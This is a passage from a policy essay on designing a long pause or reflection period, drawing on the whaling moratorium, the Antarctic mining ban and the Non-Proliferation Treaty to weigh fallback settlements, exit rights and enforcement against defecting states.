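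Officials could count only lasting changes in the overall result, so that people who switched back and forth would cancel themselves out. But honest changes in opposite directions would cancel out too. A low figure also doesn't prove that people have learned all they can, because an enforcer could produce one by keeping new evidence secret. Zollman's four medical researchers stopped changing their minds once they had all abandoned the better treatment, so a rule that ended the inquiry at a low figure would have left them with the wrong answer. The measure could help people decide when to hold a vote, but it should not end the pause automatically.

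### A settlement agreed in advance

People may never reach the same view or even compatible ones, so the parties could agree before the pause on what will happen if the debate fails. They might divide the reachable resources by a formula, or let whichever coalition wins under an agreed voting system decide. This fallback would keep deadlock from prolonging the pause forever, and a party that dislikes delay may be more willing to join if it knows the delay will end.

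But a fallback also affects how people argue. Suppose two parties will divide a future worth 100, and the fallback is an equal split. If the debate starts to favour a split of 70 to 30, the party due to get 30 can refuse to agree and wait for its 50. A less generous fallback would reduce the incentive to stall. If each party got only 20, and later generations decided what to do with the remaining 60, both would prefer any agreement that gave each more than 20.

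A meagre fallback can lead a party to defect before the deadline. In the earlier example of deterrence, a party could expect 40 from defecting, so it would defect if it foresaw a deadlock followed by a fallback worth 20. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to catch at least two-thirds of violations, compared with half in the original example. Like a guaranteed share, a fallback therefore has to be more generous when detection is poor.

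The founders would also write the fallback based on the moral views they held before the reflection. A formula that divided the galaxies among states might leave nothing for animals or digital minds, even if centuries of debate had persuaded most people that they mattered. Later generations should be able to amend the fallback, but not so easily that a group about to lose under it could rewrite it.

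### The whaling moratorium

The ban on commercial whaling shows how such voting rules can work over several decades. Under Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), each member government has one vote in a commission, and three-quarters of those voting must agree to change the catch limits. A government that objects in time, initially within 90 days, is not bound by the change until it withdraws its objection. Governments may also let their citizens kill whales for scientific research, on whatever conditions they think fit. A member can leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January.

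In 1982 the members voted for the moratorium by 25 to 7, one vote more than they needed, with five abstentions. The amendment, which appears in the University of Oregon's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. It also required the commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits. But the ban had no end date, so the limits stayed at zero as long as members could not agree on new ones.

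The International Whaling Commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a safe way to set catch limits for plentiful stocks. According to the commission's *The 'moratorium'*, the members accepted the method but agreed that they also needed an inspection scheme before anyone could resume hunting. They never agreed on the scheme. In 2006 they voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the ban no longer necessary, but lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes.

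Hanson could cite this as a temporary pause that a minority made permanent. But several governments had come to oppose killing whales however large the stocks were. If they were right, the moratorium gave people time to notice a moral error, as a long reflection is supposed to do. We cannot tell from the voting record whether people learned something during the pause or whether one side merely benefited from the default.

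Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban in time, according to a note in the same treaty collection, the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections. Norway and Russia did not, so the ban does not bind them. Norway killed about 14,000 whales under its objection between 1986 and 2018, based on the figures in *Total catches since 1986*.

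Japan's withdrawal of its objections took effect in stages in 1987 and 1988. In the 1987/88 season Japan began hunting whales in the Antarctic under scientific permits, and by early 2019 it had killed about 12,000 there. Australia sued in 2010, and the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014) summarises the judgment. The court held that a government cannot make whaling scientific just by calling it so. It asked whether the programme involved research, and whether its design and use of killing were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

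Japan's programme passed the first part of this test but failed the second. It planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each year. Over seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, yet Japan never revised the programme's aims or targets. The programme killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from it, and neither concerned its objectives. The court ordered Japan, by 12 votes to 4, to revoke the permits.

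This test would be useful in a long pause that exempted some research. Judges would only have to decide whether, for example, a training run was far larger than its stated purpose required, not which science was worthwhile. But the whaling case took almost four years, and the hunt continued during that time. The judgment also left Japan free to design another programme, as Payne (2014) noted at the time in *Australia v. Japan*. Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic the next season, but caught 335 the season after.

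In 2018 Japan tried to change the voting rule. According to IISD's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018), Japan's proposals would have set new catch limits and let a simple majority change them in future. Members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27, according to the International Whaling Commission, so it would have failed even under a simple majority. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) says the vote had shown that members with different views of whaling could not coexist in the commission. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

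When Japan left the International Whaling Commission, it also stopped hunting in the Antarctic. Some experts quoted in Dawn's *Japan leaves IWC to restart commercial whale hunts* thought this would save the government money while letting it keep a tough pro-whaling position. Japan also said it would calculate its catches by the commission's scientific method and continue to share its data. Its lawful exit ended the hunt that had caused the most conflict, but also freed it from the ban on commercial whaling elsewhere.

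The ban survived another challenge in 2026. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, but it was no longer under consideration by the last day of the meeting, according to Kessler (2026) in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. At the same meeting, a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the required three-quarters majority, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. The threshold that protects the ban also keeps its supporters from extending it. Environmental groups told the newspaper that Japan had assembled an alliance of African and Caribbean states that now represents its interests in the commission. If so, a country that has left the commission can still influence its votes through allies.

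The moratorium greatly reduced whaling even though it bound only some whalers. Japan and the Soviet Union together killed almost 5,000 whales in the Antarctic in 1985/86, and Japan alone killed 333 there in 2017/18. A pause can work despite such exceptions if the damage grows gradually. A ban on self-replicating probes could not let governments exempt themselves by objecting, because the first to object could lawfully launch them.

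### The mining ban in Antarctica

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, although people often say that it expires in 2048. The ban is part of the Madrid Protocol, which members of the Antarctic Treaty signed in 1991. The protocol forbids any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. In 1988, the members had negotiated a convention that would have allowed regulated mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it.

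The protocol came into force in January 1998. Until 2048, lifting the mining ban requires the consent of every state with a vote under the treaty. After that, any of those states can call a review conference. A majority of all the parties could then adopt a change, if that majority included three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. To take effect, the change would need ratification by three-quarters of the states with a vote at that time, including all of the original 26. The states would also need a binding system for deciding whether to allow any mining, and on what conditions. If each of the 26 had a 0.9 probability of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 6 per cent.

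The protocol also contains an exit, which keeps this from being close to a permanent veto. The United States insisted on the exit before it would sign. If a conference adopts a change that has not come into force three years later, any party may give notice and leave two years after that, so the first exit could hardly come before 2053. A state that wants to keep the ban can still refuse to ratify a popular change, but its refusal may lead others to leave, which gives it a reason to compromise. Those that want to mine must first persuade a large majority and then wait for years.

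No state has mined in Antarctica under the ban, and the treaty's members formally reaffirmed it in 2016. This is only modest evidence that the ban works, because mining under thick ice and in stormy seas would probably lose money anyway. The exemption for research may also cause trouble, as a similar exemption did with whaling. Russian ships have surveyed sediments off the coast that may hold oil. Russia describes the work as science, but critics call it prospecting.

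### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, forbids all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. Its founders could not agree to make it permanent, so they gave it an initial term of 25 years. A majority of the members would then decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in 1995 to decide how long to extend it. Countries without nuclear weapons could use the decision to press the five nuclear powers to disarm, and some wanted 25-year terms so they could do so again at each renewal. More than a hundred states had sponsored indefinite extension, so it clearly had a majority, and the conference adopted it without a vote. In return, members agreed to stronger reviews every five years, a set of principles on disarmament and a resolution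 on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

Indefinite extension removed the risk that the treaty would lapse during a quarrel, but it also took away the non-nuclear states' strongest means of pressure. Review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, but the treaty continued. In a long pause, parties that gave up periodic renewal would need another way to make the enforcer and the great powers answer complaints. Because the 1995 conference did not vote, nobody knows exactly how many members would have preferred a shorter extension. A secret ballot would have shown this without endangering the result.

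Any member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and to the UN Security Council, but it can leave even if no court or council accepts the explanation.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium and asked to visit two more sites, it gave notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice the day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it was leaving immediately, saying that only one day of the old notice remained. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

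North Korea kept its reactor and several thousand used fuel rods, from which it could extract plutonium. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, almost four years after announcing its exit. Other states knew from the announcement that it was leaving and had time to respond, but they could not agree on a response that would stop North Korea.

### How to leave without breaking the pause

A right to leave can protect dissent. A party may be more willing to join if it knows it can leave should the others use the pause to take control. The threat of leaving also gives an outvoted party a way to make the majority listen. But an easy exit can weaken the opposition that stays behind. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation may lose the people best able to change it if its most dissatisfied members can readily leave. Japan, for example, could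 no longer vote to lift the whaling ban after it left the International Whaling Commission.

The same right gives a defector a seemingly legitimate way to prepare. A state can gather forbidden equipment under the pretext of peaceful use, invent a grievance and give notice only when it is nearly ready. It may then have time to finish before the notice period ends. Even a year's notice would give the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example time to complete its forbidden training run. Other parties may then rush to leave as well. The whaling convention makes this easier, because members have a month after they receive one government's notice to give their own and leave on the same date.

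Exit rules like those in the MIRI draft, which disarm a departing state and keep it under the ban, would have blocked North Korea's route. But a party still bound by the ban after it leaves gains little by leaving, so it may prefer to cheat in secret.

An exit would be more useful if giving notice led to a review of the rule. Suppose, as before, that a party expects 30 from staying in the pause and 40 from secret defection, with a 50 per cent chance of being caught. If it gives notice, the parties have to publish the evidence on the disputed ban and vote on changing it within a year. The party thinks it has an even chance of winning a change that would raise its prospects to 60. If it loses, it stays in with its 30. Giving notice is then worth

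0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45,

which is better than cheating. If it loses the vote, it might still be tempted to defect, but its notice has warned the inspectors. If they can raise the chance of catching it from 50 to 60 per cent, defection is worth only 28, and it stays.

This works only if the party has more than a one-in-three chance of winning the vote. With a smaller chance, giving notice is worth less than 40, so the party does better to say nothing and start building. The enforcer must also not treat the notice as proof of guilt. It could send more inspectors to the party's launch sites and data centres, but if it froze the party's campaign funds or arrested its leaders, the next party that wanted to leave would hide its plans.
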